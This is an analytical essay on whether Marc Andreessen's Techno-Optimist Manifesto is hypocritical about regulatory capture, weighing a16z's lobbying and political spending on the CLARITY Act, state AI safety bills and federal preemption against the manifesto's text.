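# The hypocrisy objection to Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto on regulation

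## What the manifesto says about regulation, and the charge against it

The American investor Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on October 16, 2023, on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. In it, he argues that technology and free markets together drive nearly all human progress, and he lists the ideas and institutions that he thinks stand in the way. One of them is regulatory capture, which roughly means an industry bending public rules to its own advantage. Critics call this hypocrisy, arguing that Andreessen Horowitz does the same when it spends heavily to get rules on cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence that suit the companies it has invested in.

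### Andreessen's firm and how it makes money

Andreessen helped write Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, and co-founded the browser company Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started Andreessen Horowitz, which most people call a16z. The firm invested early in Facebook, Instagram and the crypto exchange Coinbase. When it announced new funds in January 2026, the Reuters reporters Sophia and Hu put its assets under management at more than $90 billion. Garfinkle (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz’s shiny, new $15 billion*, calls it the most talked-about brand in venture capital, and a controversial one.

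A venture firm invests mostly other people's money. Usually, according to the NYU Entrepreneurial Institute (2025), the partners raise a fund from university endowments, pension funds and rich individuals, buy stakes in young companies, take 2% of the fund each year as a fee, and keep 20% of the profits. a16z raised a $2.2 billion crypto fund in May 2026, according to *a16z Raises $1.1 Billion For The Machine Age Fund* (2026), by its law firm, Cooley. On the usual terms, which may differ from a16z's own, the firm would collect $44 million a year from this fund however it performed, and about $440 million of the gain if the holdings doubled in value. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the fund is "100% dedicated" to crypto entrepreneurs, so its managers are not planning to move into another industry if the law becomes unfavorable to crypto.

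Regulation can change the value of an investment. If a regulator decides that a crypto token is a security, like a share of stock, exchanges may have to register or stop trading it, and its price is likely to fall. If a state requires every AI developer to pay for safety audits, the cost is a heavier burden for a startup with twelve employees than for Google. A friendlier rule can raise the value of a stake in a company even though the company itself has not changed.

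The partners say openly that policy matters to them. In *Why Are We Here?*, Horowitz (2026) calls AI and crypto "the key architectures of the future" and warns that America will probably lose its technological lead if a16z fails to push national policy "in the right direction". The firm also states candidly, in the boilerplate legal notice at the foot of the manifesto's web page, that it is "acting in its own financial interest" in its token investments.

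### What Andreessen wrote about government

Most of the relevant passages come late in the essay, under the heading "The Enemy". Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He writes that a "mass demoralization campaign" has attacked technology for six decades under various names, and he lists twelve. The names most closely related to regulation are "Precautionary Principle", "trust and safety" and "risk management".

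The precautionary principle is the view that governments may restrict a technology that could cause serious harm, even without proof that it will. Trust and safety is the work online companies do to limit abuse, fraud and harmful content on their services. It is largely a private activity, although laws can require it. Andreessen does not explain what he means by risk management, which could cover almost anything a bank or a hospital does to avoid disaster.

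The manifesto later devotes a paragraph to the precautionary principle, which Andreessen calls "deeply immoral". He says it would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire. His example is nuclear power. He claims the principle's inventors meant to stop the large-scale use of civilian reactors, and he calls their success "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He cites no source for this history, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. He objects that people who count the harms a technology might do, and forget the harms of going without it, will block things that would have left everyone better off.

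He applies the same reasoning to AI. He writes that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them, he adds, "is a form of murder". 404 Media's headline, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"*, replaces his word "deceleration" with "regulation". That is a fair guess at what he meant, since regulation is the most obvious way to slow AI down, but a company can also slow down by choice, and some rules speed a technology up.

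The hypocrisy charge rests mostly on this line: "Our enemy is corruption, regulatory capture, monopolies, cartels." Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the public rules or agencies that regulate it toward its own interests and away from the public's. An industry can do this by getting the government to add rules that keep competitors out or to weaken rules that protect everyone else. Andreessen does not say which of these he means.

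On the day the essay appeared, Jones (2023) pointed out in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* that this line is Andreessen's only mention of regulation. A search of the text finds no other word beginning with "regulat-" and no use of the word "government". The Defiant noted with some puzzlement, in *There is No Mention of Crypto in Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Essay*, that the essay doesn't mention crypto either, even though a16z had invested billions in it.

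This helps the critics, because the one use of regulation that Andreessen condemns by name is the use they accuse his firm of. But he never says that regulation as such is wrong, so asking for some regulation doesn't break any rule he laid down, which weakens their case. The essay's tone is hostile. He lists "statism", "central planning", "bureaucracy" and "vetocracy" (a system in which too many people can say no) among his enemies, and he thinks central planners can never know what buyers and sellers know. Still, whatever standard he holds is narrower than "government should stay out". He praises President Nixon's 1973 call for a thousand nuclear plants, which was a government program, and he is glad that markets create the wealth to pay for basic research, welfare programs and national defense.

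Andreessen had been complaining about regulatory capture since at least 2014. In December of that year, Utah tried to ban Zenefits, a software startup that a16z had backed, and he called this a "classic example of regulatory capture" on Twitter. The firm kept the post on its website under the title *How ‘Regulatory Capture’ Benefits Incumbents… and Hurts Consumers* (2014). In July 2023, Fortune (2023) reported him saying that big AI companies were lobbying to shut out startups and open-source software. Both complaints were about rules that keep out newcomers of the kind he invests in.

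### What would count as hypocrisy

Hypocrisy is professing a standard, usually to blame others, while not holding oneself to it. The word is used loosely about rich people who voice opinions, and much of the criticism of Andreessen is about something other than hypocrisy.

Much of the criticism is about self-interest rather than hypocrisy. An investor who lobbies for a tax cut and admits that she wants the money is not a hypocrite, because she has not betrayed any principle she professed. Andreessen would hardly be troubled by the charge of self-interest, because his manifesto quotes Adam Smith on the butcher, the brewer and the baker, who feed us out of self-love, and adds that markets work even when people are not well intentioned. 404 Media remarked that he had written earlier essays to support his investments. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, objects that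 the firm spends tens of millions of dollars on AI policy while it funds companies that break existing rules. Both complaints may be right, and serious, but neither depends on what the manifesto says.

It is also not hypocritical to attack regulatory capture in 2014, later decide that it is harmless, and then lobby for favors. But Andreessen has given no sign of changing his mind. On January 1, 2026, a16z reposted the episode of its show in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto, with a link to the full text.

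Inconsistency also differs from hypocrisy in that it requires only conflicting statements, not conduct. Andreessen writes that markets prevent monopolies, and later that monopolies are an enemy of progress. These claims may be consistent, for example if monopolies survive only with help from the state. Even if they aren't, he could hold both in good faith, and nothing he does with his money would show whether they conflict.

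Andreessen's firm, a16z, treats hypocrisy as a real fault. In the essay *The Precautionary Empire*, it accuses policymakers of hypocrisy in how government treats entrepreneurs.

### The critics

Dave Karpf, who teaches digital politics at George Washington University, makes the charge most neatly, in a parenthetical joke. His *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism* (2023) discusses Horowitz's announcement that the firm would start funding political candidates. Karpf found "a bit of additional comedy" in the fact that Andreessen had just named regulatory capture as an enemy, and added, "I suppose it's only regulatory capture when someone else is benefiting from it."

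Karpf calls the spending the most common type of corporate behavior, in which a company gives money to politicians who will help its investments. He finds it funny because the company claims to be above that sort of thing. In the same announcement, Horowitz himself contrasted the company with the big technology companies, which he said were "more interested in regulatory capture and preserving their monopolies", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz to Back Pro-Tech Political Candidates* (2023). He therefore explicitly blamed others, which the definition of hypocrisy usually includes.

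Karpf's article documents the conduct less well. He reads Horowitz "between the lines" as saying that regulators should leave a16z's own portfolio alone but are free to go after its competitors. In the words Karpf quotes, Horowitz asks for "clear regulation to eliminate bad actors" in crypto, which is not regulatory capture on its face. The joke works only if the firm has sought rules that serve its holdings at the public's expense.

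Karpf returned to the subject the following summer, after a16z had begun to present itself as the champion of startups, in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024). He argues that the firm's partners "aren't actual libertarians", since they want the government to leave their companies alone and also to buy from them. He says they oppose Big Tech when it competes with their startups and welcome it when it offers to acquire them. This accusation is broader than the joke about capture, and the manifesto gives it less support. Andreessen never calls himself a libertarian in the manifesto, and he wants a strong national defense, which requires suppliers.

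In *Everything Looks Like A Nail*, Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, calls Andreessen "a hypocrite" and the essay "steeped in hypocrisy". His evidence is mostly about how much Andreessen owes to the state. Public agencies paid for the early internet, on which Andreessen made his first fortune. Some of a16z's defense companies could not exist without government customers. Federal intervention after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 saved money that, according to Zitron, the firm would otherwise have mostly lost. Andreessen also attacks regulatory capture, yet he seems to admire SpaceX, which Zitron accuses of exerting "massive control" over the agencies that fund it.

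These examples vary widely in strength. Building a business on publicly funded research is not regulatory capture, and Andreessen lists basic research among the things he wants market wealth to pay for. The bank rescue fits better, because he praises "market discipline" and warns of what happens without it. But Zitron does not show that Andreessen asked for the rescue, and accepting help is less serious than lobbying for it. SpaceX is the most relevant example. a16z confirms that it invested in the company, so Andreessen has a financial stake in it as well as admiration for it. If SpaceX controls its regulators or those who pay it, he profits from something he calls an enemy, but Zitron asserts that control without demonstrating it.

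Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* uses other items on the list against him. Andreessen attacks "tech ethics", but a16z has a written code of ethics; he attacks "trust and safety", but he sits on the board of Meta, which employs a large staff to do it. The code of ethics is weak evidence of hypocrisy, since US securities rules require registered investment advisers to have one. The point about Meta is stronger. But Axios also suggests a defence, that he may have used quotation marks to signal that these are decent ideas people have taken too far. That reading is plausible for "trust and safety", which he mentions once, but not for the precautionary principle, which he wants to "jettison" altogether, or for regulatory capture, which he never puts in quotation marks.

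A more recent accusation is that Andreessen has stayed silent about AI oversight under Trump. He and Horowitz backed Donald Trump in 2024, partly over President Biden's plans for AI oversight, which Andreessen said "would impose tyranny", according to Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate*. By June 2026 the Trump administration had made Anthropic switch off two of its models and OpenAI limit the release of another. Techdirt's founder, Mike Masnick, heard only "crickets" from the pair, the site reported. In *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) he concludes that they wanted all along to "write the rules in a way that helped them personally". Their silence is weak evidence of a motive, since they may have objected in private or thought it unwise to object in public. But it does suggest that they apply their standard on regulation more readily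 to opponents than to friends.

### The argument in steps

None of these critics sets out the charge formally, and most go no further than calling Andreessen a hypocrite. That counts against what he says about regulation only if his conduct bears on the worth of his argument.

It also needs a link between the man and the firm. Andreessen wrote the manifesto, while a16z does the lobbying, and the notice on the firm's website states that posts there express the views of their authors and not of the firm. 404 Media skipped over this when it quoted him as writing "We [a16z] believe". But he co-founded the firm and helps to run it, so he cannot plausibly treat its political work as somebody else's business. With that granted, the objection runs as follows:

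1. In the manifesto, Andreessen condemns certain uses of government, and regulatory capture by name.
2. His firm, a16z, seeks rules that favor its own investments.
3. Seeking such rules breaks the standard in step 1.
4. So Andreessen is a hypocrite.
5. So his case against regulation deserves less weight.

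## What Andreessen Horowitz has asked governments for

Step 2 of the argument, that a16z seeks rules that favor its own investments, can largely be checked against lobbying and election filings. The firm has asked governments to remove existing rules, drop proposed ones, write new ones, and leave decisions to another level of government. Some of these requests fit the charge much better than others.

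### A new law for crypto

In crypto, the firm mainly wants a new law. No American statute sets a general rule for which crypto tokens are securities, so the answer has depended on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks and bonds. According to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), the SEC policed crypto aggressively under President Biden and changed course under Trump, whose SEC chair used to advise the industry. The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, or CLARITY Act, would set a rule by statute and divide crypto regulation between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a far smaller agency that would do most of the work.

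The version that the House passed in July 2025 works roughly like this:

1. A company raises money by selling tokens. It need not register the sale as it would a sale of shares, provided that it files disclosures with the SEC and intends its blockchain to become "mature" within four years.
2. The buyers trade the tokens among themselves on exchanges that register with the CFTC.
3. Until the blockchain is mature, the company keeps reporting to the SEC, and insiders face limits on how soon and how much they can sell.
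4. The company, or someone else connected with the token, certifies to the SEC that the blockchain is a "mature blockchain system", which means that no person or group controls it. Among other tests, the code must be open and no controlling group may own 20% or more of the tokens.
5. The SEC has 60 days to object. If it doesn't, the company's reports to the SEC can stop and the limits on insiders ease, which leaves the CFTC as the token's main regulator.

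The Senate later worked from a text of more than 600 pages, in which some of these details may differ.

Suppose a venture fund pays $10 million for 10% of a new token's supply, and the stake rises to $30 million. Without the bill, a hostile SEC chair could sue the company for selling unregistered securities, and American exchanges might drop the token. If that halved the token's price, the fund's gain would shrink from $20 million to $5 million, and the managers' usual 20% share from $4 million to $1 million. With the bill, once certification takes effect, a later SEC chair would find it hard to reopen the question of whether the token is a security, and the fund could sell more freely. The current SEC is already friendly to crypto, so the bill would mostly protect the fund against a future SEC that isn't.

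a16z pressed for a test of this kind. In a letter to the Senate Banking Committee in the summer of 2025, its crypto arm argued for judging a token by who controls its network, and warned that the committee's first draft left loopholes. So it was not simply asking for the weakest law on offer. But it was asking for a law that would make tokens like those it holds safer to own and easier to sell.

The main dispute is whether the public would gain too. Critics told NPR that the industry prefers the CFTC because it expects lighter regulation from it. Industry executives deny this, and a vice chair of the exchange Coinbase, an early a16z investment, argued that people who hate crypto should also want it regulated. Both sides have a point. A small regulator with clear powers may protect investors better than a large one that changes its policy every four years, but only if Congress pays for the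 staff.

A Senate vote to advance the Clarity Act failed 49 to 50 on September 15, 2026, short of the 60 votes needed. All the Democrats and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

### Fighting state AI bills

On AI, a16z has put much of its effort into stopping or narrowing state bills. The best known is California's SB 1047 of 2024, which would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, submit to outside audits and face lawsuits over catastrophic damage. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of Andreessen, reports that a16z paid one California lobbying company $129,750 in 2023 and 2024 to oppose the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

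a16z gives its reasons in *The Precautionary Empire*, which claims that SB 1047 would have banned open source, required audits that were nearly impossible to pass, and spread liability widely, and that "some versions" would have hit hobbyists as hard as tech giants. The bill did not ban open-source models, though a developer might reasonably have feared lawsuits over what strangers did with a model it had given away. By a16z's own wording, the complaint about hobbyists applies only to some versions.

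A clearer example of step 2 is AB 1064, a California bill to protect children from harmful AI chatbots. a16z paid lobbyists to oppose it, and Newsom vetoed this one too. Johnston surveyed 18 of the firm's investments for The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. They included companion apps that he says are linked to suicide and to disturbing behavior toward children. Johnston chose the most notorious investments, so they aren't a representative sample of a16z's companies. Still, the firm opposed a bill that could have restricted products it had invested in.

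Other links in the survey are looser. a16z put $1 million into Doublespeed, which runs thousands of fake social media accounts so that AI-generated advertising looks like the work of real people. In early 2026 the firm also paid a New York lobbyist to work on a bill that would require AI companies to attach data about origin to synthetic content. That requirement might well hurt Doublespeed, but the Revolving Door Project doesn't say whether a16z supported or opposed the bill.

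New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for large AI developers, became law in December 2025, after lobbying by a16z, OpenAI and others had narrowed it considerably. In Illinois, two groups with ties to a16z took opposite sides on a similar bill, SB 315. Build American AI, the advocacy arm of a super PAC that the firm funds, tweeted in support, while the American Innovators Network, a coalition that includes a16z, criticized it. The journalist Ian Krietzberg suspected the firm of hedging its bets, but the two groups each have several backers and may simply have disagreed.

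### What the firm would have Congress do

a16z does want some AI law. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* contains nine proposals. Fraud and discrimination should stay illegal when someone commits them with AI. Children under 13 should need a parent's consent to use AI services, and parents of teenagers should be able to set time limits and privacy controls. Developers of powerful base models should publish a short list of "AI model facts".

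That list includes who built the model, when it was released, what period its training data covers, its intended uses, the languages it supports, and its terms of use. None of it concerns dangerous abilities or safety tests. The roadmap suggests that a federal office could test models for national security risks, including the ability to evade human control, but it doesn't propose requiring developers to hire auditors. The roadmap's proposals would burden both large and small companies much less than SB 1047.

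Several of the other proposals would help the firm's companies directly. a16z wants public money for computing power and data that startups could use, and government purchasing rules that small firms can meet. It also wants some existing rules removed, such as the "archaic" ones for how banks check their models, which it says keep banks from using AI against cyberattacks. According to the Revolving Door Project, Andreessen and others had earlier made a bigger request, urging Trump to cancel Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he did on his first day back in office.

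Some of these favors would benefit many people besides a16z. Students could use the public data, and banks' customers would gain from better defenses. Step 2 still applies to these favors, because a rule can benefit an investor and the public at once, but they are weak evidence of capture.

### Moving the decision to Washington

The firm's most controversial request is for federal preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law. a16z wants Congress to regulate how companies build AI models, and to leave the states free to punish harmful uses within their borders. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that AI lobbying is really about which level of government regulates. That goes a little far, given how much a16z has spent on the content of individual bills, but the choice of venue can matter a great deal. If Congress bars the states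 from regulating a subject and then passes nothing strict itself, companies get weak rules without having to defend them in all fifty states.

The main argument in a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* is that a startup that has to change its product for each new state law must take engineers away from building it. Large platforms can bear that burden, but it could "cripple" small ones. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* adds a constitutional argument. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states, and courts have read into this an implied limit on how states may affect that trade, even when Congress has not acted. a16z thinks that state rules on model development outside a state's borders risk breaking that limit.

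The argument about compliance costs is strongest against a system in which every developer must file different paperwork in each of the fifty states. It is weaker against laws that apply only to very large companies, as the frontier safety laws in California and New York mostly do, because a small startup has nothing to file under them.

Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a moratorium on them to a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it, according to the Center for American Progress. But in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge "cumbersome" state AI rules. The Revolving Door Project cites Bloomberg reporting that a16z helped shape the order, and Andreessen had written on X a month earlier that a "50-state patchwork is a startup killer". The order can't repeal state laws, so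 the agencies still have to win in court or put pressure on the states.

a16z evidently has unusual access. According to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly call the firm before anyone else outside government when they consider a move on AI. One former White House official went further and told Bloomberg that the firm's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, could veto any AI proposal. That is one unnamed person's account, and the Trump administration's later orders to AI companies suggest that any veto had limits.

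In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for avoiding catastrophes, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A federal office would license independent auditors to check whether those plans were adequate.

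Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls this the best federal framework for advanced AI so far but concludes that, as written, it would do more harm than good. He would accept replacing the state safety laws with an equivalent federal one. But he worries that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how many other state laws the courts would use it to strike down.

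The draft separates building a model from using it, much as a16z does in its roadmap. The audits go well beyond anything a16z proposed there, although the revenue threshold would spare startups and put the cost on giants such as OpenAI, in which the firm also has a stake. So a16z had reasons both to like the draft and to oppose it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) includes an objection to the audits from the trade group NetChoice, but no reaction from a16z. It would be unfair to count the draft as something the firm either asked for or fought.

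### The money

a16z pays for this work in two main ways. It lobbies officials directly, and it gives to super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Fairshake is the crypto industry's main super PAC, and Leading the Future, which began in 2025, supports candidates who favor light regulation of AI.

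| Purpose | Period | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying | 2023 | $950,000 | a16z |
| Federal lobbying | 2024 | $1.8 million | a16z |
| Federal lobbying | 2025 | about $3.5 million | a16z |
| Federal lobbying | January to March 2026 | $660,000 | a16z |
| Fairshake and its affiliates | 2024 elections | $47 million | a16z |
| Fairshake and its affiliates | 2026 elections, to July 1 | $47.5 million | a16z |
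| Leading the Future | from 2025 | about $50 million | a16z and its founders |

The lobbying figures for 2023 and 2024 come from filings that TechCrunch read and The American Bazaar reported. The 2025 figure is the Revolving Door Project's three-year total of $6.24 million minus the figures for 2023 and 2024. The Revolving Door Project also lists what a16z paid each outside lobbying company, but a firm's own filings normally include such payments, so adding them would count the money twice. The two Fairshake figures also come from the Revolving Door Project. Americans for Financial Reform, another critic, gives a figure of $44 million for 2024, apparently because it leaves out the affiliates, and says this was about a quarter of Fairshake's total fundraising.

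The sources disagree about how much Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave to Leading the Future. The Revolving Door Project counts $50 million from the firm and another $25 million from Andreessen personally. Follow the Crypto, which combines gifts from the firm, its partners and its staff, counts $50 million in total. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) attributes $25 million in the April filing to the two founders rather than the firm. The Revolving Door Project probably counted some of the founders' money twice. Its figures for the two super PACs add up to $122.5 million, while the New York Times, as relayed by the Latin Times, put all federal giving by the firm and both founders at just over $115 million. The Times total may be from earlier in the year, but $50 million is the safer figure for Leading the Future.

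Even at the lower figure, the sums are very large. The same count put a16z and its founders ahead of George Soros and Elon Musk among known donors in the 2026 elections. Some totals in circulation are larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports over $180 million in political gifts from AI companies and their leaders, including money from Anthropic, which funds candidates on the other side of the argument.

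### What the money obtained

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York state legislator who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in a Democratic primary. The super PAC spent $8.2 million against him, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), and he lost. Larger totals for the race that include spending by his supporters don't measure a16z's spending, and even the $8.2 million came from a fund with several donors. The winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so defeating Bores did not gain the super PAC an ally on the issue, though other candidates may have taken his defeat as a warning.

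By October 16, less than three weeks before the midterm elections, the super PAC Leading the Future was struggling. It had reported no new donations in the previous quarter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had withdrawn a $25 million gift after protests from his staff, and an aide to Ron Conway, another large donor, said Conway regretted giving. The PAC had spent $28.4 million and still had over $20 million, but Hashim and Irwin found that most of its recent spending had gone to races that were not close. It had even supported a candidate who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

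The firm has had mixed results in government, though better ones than its super PAC has had in elections. Newsom vetoed two bills that a16z opposed, but he signed another it had lobbied against, SB 53, a lighter successor to SB 1047. Trump signed the order on state laws, but the Senate rejected the moratorium and blocked the CLARITY Act. Filings can't show that a16z's money decided any of these outcomes, since many other companies wanted the same results and the politicians had their own reasons.

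Critics often go beyond the filings to explain such outcomes. The Revolving Door Project notes that a16z lobbied the Department of Health and Human Services, and that the department then proposed to scrap a rule requiring makers of health software to disclose how they test AI tools. Both the lobbying and the proposal are on record, but the link between them is an inference. The claim that a16z acts only for profit is also an inference, since its partners may sincerely believe that lighter rules are good for everyone. Whatever their motives, Step 2 requires only that the firm ask for rules that favor its investments, as it did with the crypto bill and AB 1064.

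## Whether the lobbying contradicts the manifesto

Step 3 of the objection is that seeking favorable rules breaks the standard Andreessen set in the manifesto. He left that standard rather vague. He might oppose regulation in general, or rules that restrict a technology before anyone has shown it does harm, or only regulatory capture.

### If he opposes all regulation

Many readers take the manifesto as an attack on regulation as such. Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington* describes the founders' "techno-optimist" ideology as treating government regulation as an enemy of human progress. Karpf says techno-optimists want venture capital portfolios to be as close to unregulated as possible. If that were Andreessen's standard, step 3 would be easy to establish. The crypto bill and the "AI model facts" that a16z wants developers to publish would both create new rules, which someone who opposed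 all regulation could not consistently ask for.

But the text barely supports this reading, since Andreessen's only mention of regulation is of regulatory capture. Two months after the manifesto, Horowitz (2023) wrote in *Politics and the Future* that "high quality regulation can enable an industry to thrive while protecting consumers", and gave the internet rules of the 1990s as his example. Horowitz didn't write the manifesto and may have been softening it. Still, the following summer he and Andreessen both signed a policy agenda in which they asked the government to do a lot.

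Karpf suspects that Horowitz just wants to go back to the laissez-faire 1990s. Karpf may be right, because Horowitz doesn't name the rules he admires, and one of the best-known American internet laws of that decade protected websites from lawsuits over what their users posted. But even if Horowitz likes only light regulation, he isn't against all regulation.

### If he opposes precaution

The manifesto gives much better support for a narrower standard, that governments should not restrict a technology merely because it might do harm. Most of a16z's requests on AI fit this standard. Horowitz wants AI to obey existing law "without regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs are arithmetic operations, and some laws use the number of them to determine which models are powerful enough to regulate. In *The Precautionary Empire*, a16z argues that governments should assume an innovation is legal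 "unless clearly shown to be dangerous", and that regulators should have to prove the need for a rule.

Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, said in the podcast *Matt Perault on the Little Tech Agenda* (Frazier, Perault and Patja, 2025) that this policy would leave consumer protection, civil rights and antitrust laws in place. Those laws contain no exception for AI, so prosecutors can already use them against people who do harm with it. He denied that this was a "do nothing" policy, because prosecutors would need money and technical training to bring such cases.

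Karpf doubts that a16z wants existing law enforced. He points to a 2024 memo in which the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, warned AI companies against false claims about their products, and he says a16z is fighting this kind of enforcement. If so, the firm's position would be a sham, since it offers existing law as the alternative to new rules. But Karpf cites no evidence that a16z opposed the memo. The firm did complain in 2024 about "brute force investigations" of crypto companies and predicted the same for AI, which gives his suspicion some basis.

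AB 1064, the California bill on children's chatbots, is a harder case. It covered products that companies offer to children rather than how companies train models, so a firm that wants governments to regulate harmful uses had less reason to fight it. But the firm can still claim consistency, because the bill would have restricted some chatbots before they had hurt a particular child, and anyone who consistently rejects precaution would object to that.

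a16z's position on AI is also in some tension with its position on crypto. For AI, it thinks existing law is a good starting point, including the broad federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. When the SEC applied existing securities law to crypto tokens, the firm objected to "regulation by enforcement" and asked for a new law. It explains the difference by saying that entrepreneurs can work within rules but not with uncertainty. But "unfair" and "deceptive" are imprecise too. A simpler explanation is that a16z prefers existing law to new law unless the existing law is harsh. That looks like self-interest, but it doesn't contradict anything Andreessen wrote about precaution.

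### If he opposes regulatory capture

The critics' best case rests on regulatory capture, which Andreessen names as an enemy. The fullest answer from his firm, a16z, is *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), in which he and Horowitz use "Little Tech" to mean startups. They argue that dominant companies, once startups themselves, use politics to build "a wall of laws and regulations" that keeps newcomers out. On this account, a16z resists capture when it lobbies for startups, because big companies are well represented in Washington and startups are not.

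When Perault joined Meta, its policy team had one or two dozen people, and it later grew to several hundred. Some of the companies he now works with have no policy staff or general counsel.

This defense comes from a16z itself, and nobody outside the firm seems to have published a direct answer to the charge that its lobbying contradicts the manifesto. Andreessen does have admirers elsewhere, such as the writer James Pethokoukis, who says in Faster, Please!'s *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he has yet to find a word in the manifesto he disagrees with.

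Within a week of the agenda's publication, Karpf replied that it was "just a VC wish list". Two of the agenda's complaints support him. One is about a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains, which would tax the rise in an asset's value before the owner sells it. Andreessen and Horowitz say the tax would kill both startups and venture capital. It might well make investors less willing to fund startups, but only people whose holdings have already gained value would owe it.

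The other complaint, that regulators block large companies from buying startups, is odd in an agenda about protecting small companies from big ones. If a fund owned 15% of a startup and Google bought the company for $1 billion, the fund would receive $150 million and Google would have one fewer possible competitor.

When Frazier, the podcast's host, raised the problem, Perault said he saw no conflict, because regulators should allow mergers that help competition and stop those that hurt it. Few would disagree, but that doesn't settle which mergers help. A better reply is that investors fund more startups when they expect to be able to sell them. That may be true, and it would make the request good for founders as well as a16z, but the firm gets paid whether a startup beats the incumbent or is bought by it.

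The alliances behind the lobbying also raise doubts about the Little Tech story. Gary Shapiro, head of the largest technology trade association, told an industry event that big and small tech companies "agree on everything" outside some very narrow areas. Charles Hudson, who invests in early-stage startups, disagrees, and told Gazetteer SF that these startups feel they have less and less in common with companies like Meta. But a16z has worked alongside OpenAI, a large company, on AI rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million…*, reported that Greg Brockman and a16z were backing the same super PAC.

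Companies can have the same opponent for different reasons, so the alliance doesn't prove bad faith. But it does count against the theory that strict AI rules mainly protect the largest developers. If that were true, OpenAI should have welcomed New York's RAISE Act. Instead, it lobbied to narrow the act, as a16z did.

### Whether weakening a rule counts as capture

Even if a16z creates no barriers to newcomers, it might capture regulation by getting rules weakened or removed. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). In the book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they judge that it is probably now much more common than efforts to expand regulation.

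Not everyone uses "capture" so broadly. Moss and Carpenter report that Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, thinks the term no longer means much now that companies mostly try to cut the cost of complying with rules. In the older sense, a company captured a regulator to use it against competitors.

Andreessen has consistently used the term in its older, narrower sense. His complaints about Utah's treatment of Zenefits in 2014 and about AI lobbying in 2023 both concerned rules that shut out newcomers. He made both before publishing the manifesto, so he can't have invented the narrow meaning to escape its critics. If his standard is that companies shouldn't use government to shut out competitors, then weakening a safety rule doesn't violate that standard, however bad the result for the public.

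This standard is convenient for a venture capitalist, who makes money when new companies can enter a market. Andreessen condemns regulatory capture that costs him money but doesn't mention capture that might earn him some. That is a fair criticism of his principles, but it doesn't show that he breaks them.

The critics can answer that Andreessen didn't define "regulatory capture" in the manifesto, and that many readers would take it to cover both kinds. He did nothing to correct that impression. If he meant, or let people think he meant, that industries shouldn't bend rules at the public's expense, then the hypocrisy objection depends on whether a16z has tried to do so.

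Carpenter and Moss set a high standard for proving regulatory capture. A critic has to say what the public interest is, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry deliberately caused a good part of the move. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited isn't enough. The charge against Andreessen needs a little less, because someone who tries to capture a regulator and fails has still broken a rule against capture. But intent still matters, because if the partners sincerely believe that lighter rules are better for everyone, they are not knowingly working against the public, even if they are wrong.

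### The crypto bill and preemption

The likely effects of a lobbying request are easier to check than the intentions behind it. Useful questions are who would gain, who would bear the risk, whether the request would open or close the market to newcomers, and whether it would shield whoever made it from liability.

The crypto bill would benefit a16z's funds, the exchanges, and anyone who wants to start a token project. It would open the market by making it easier for new projects to raise money. Under Andreessen's narrow definition of capture, the bill is close to the opposite of what he condemns.

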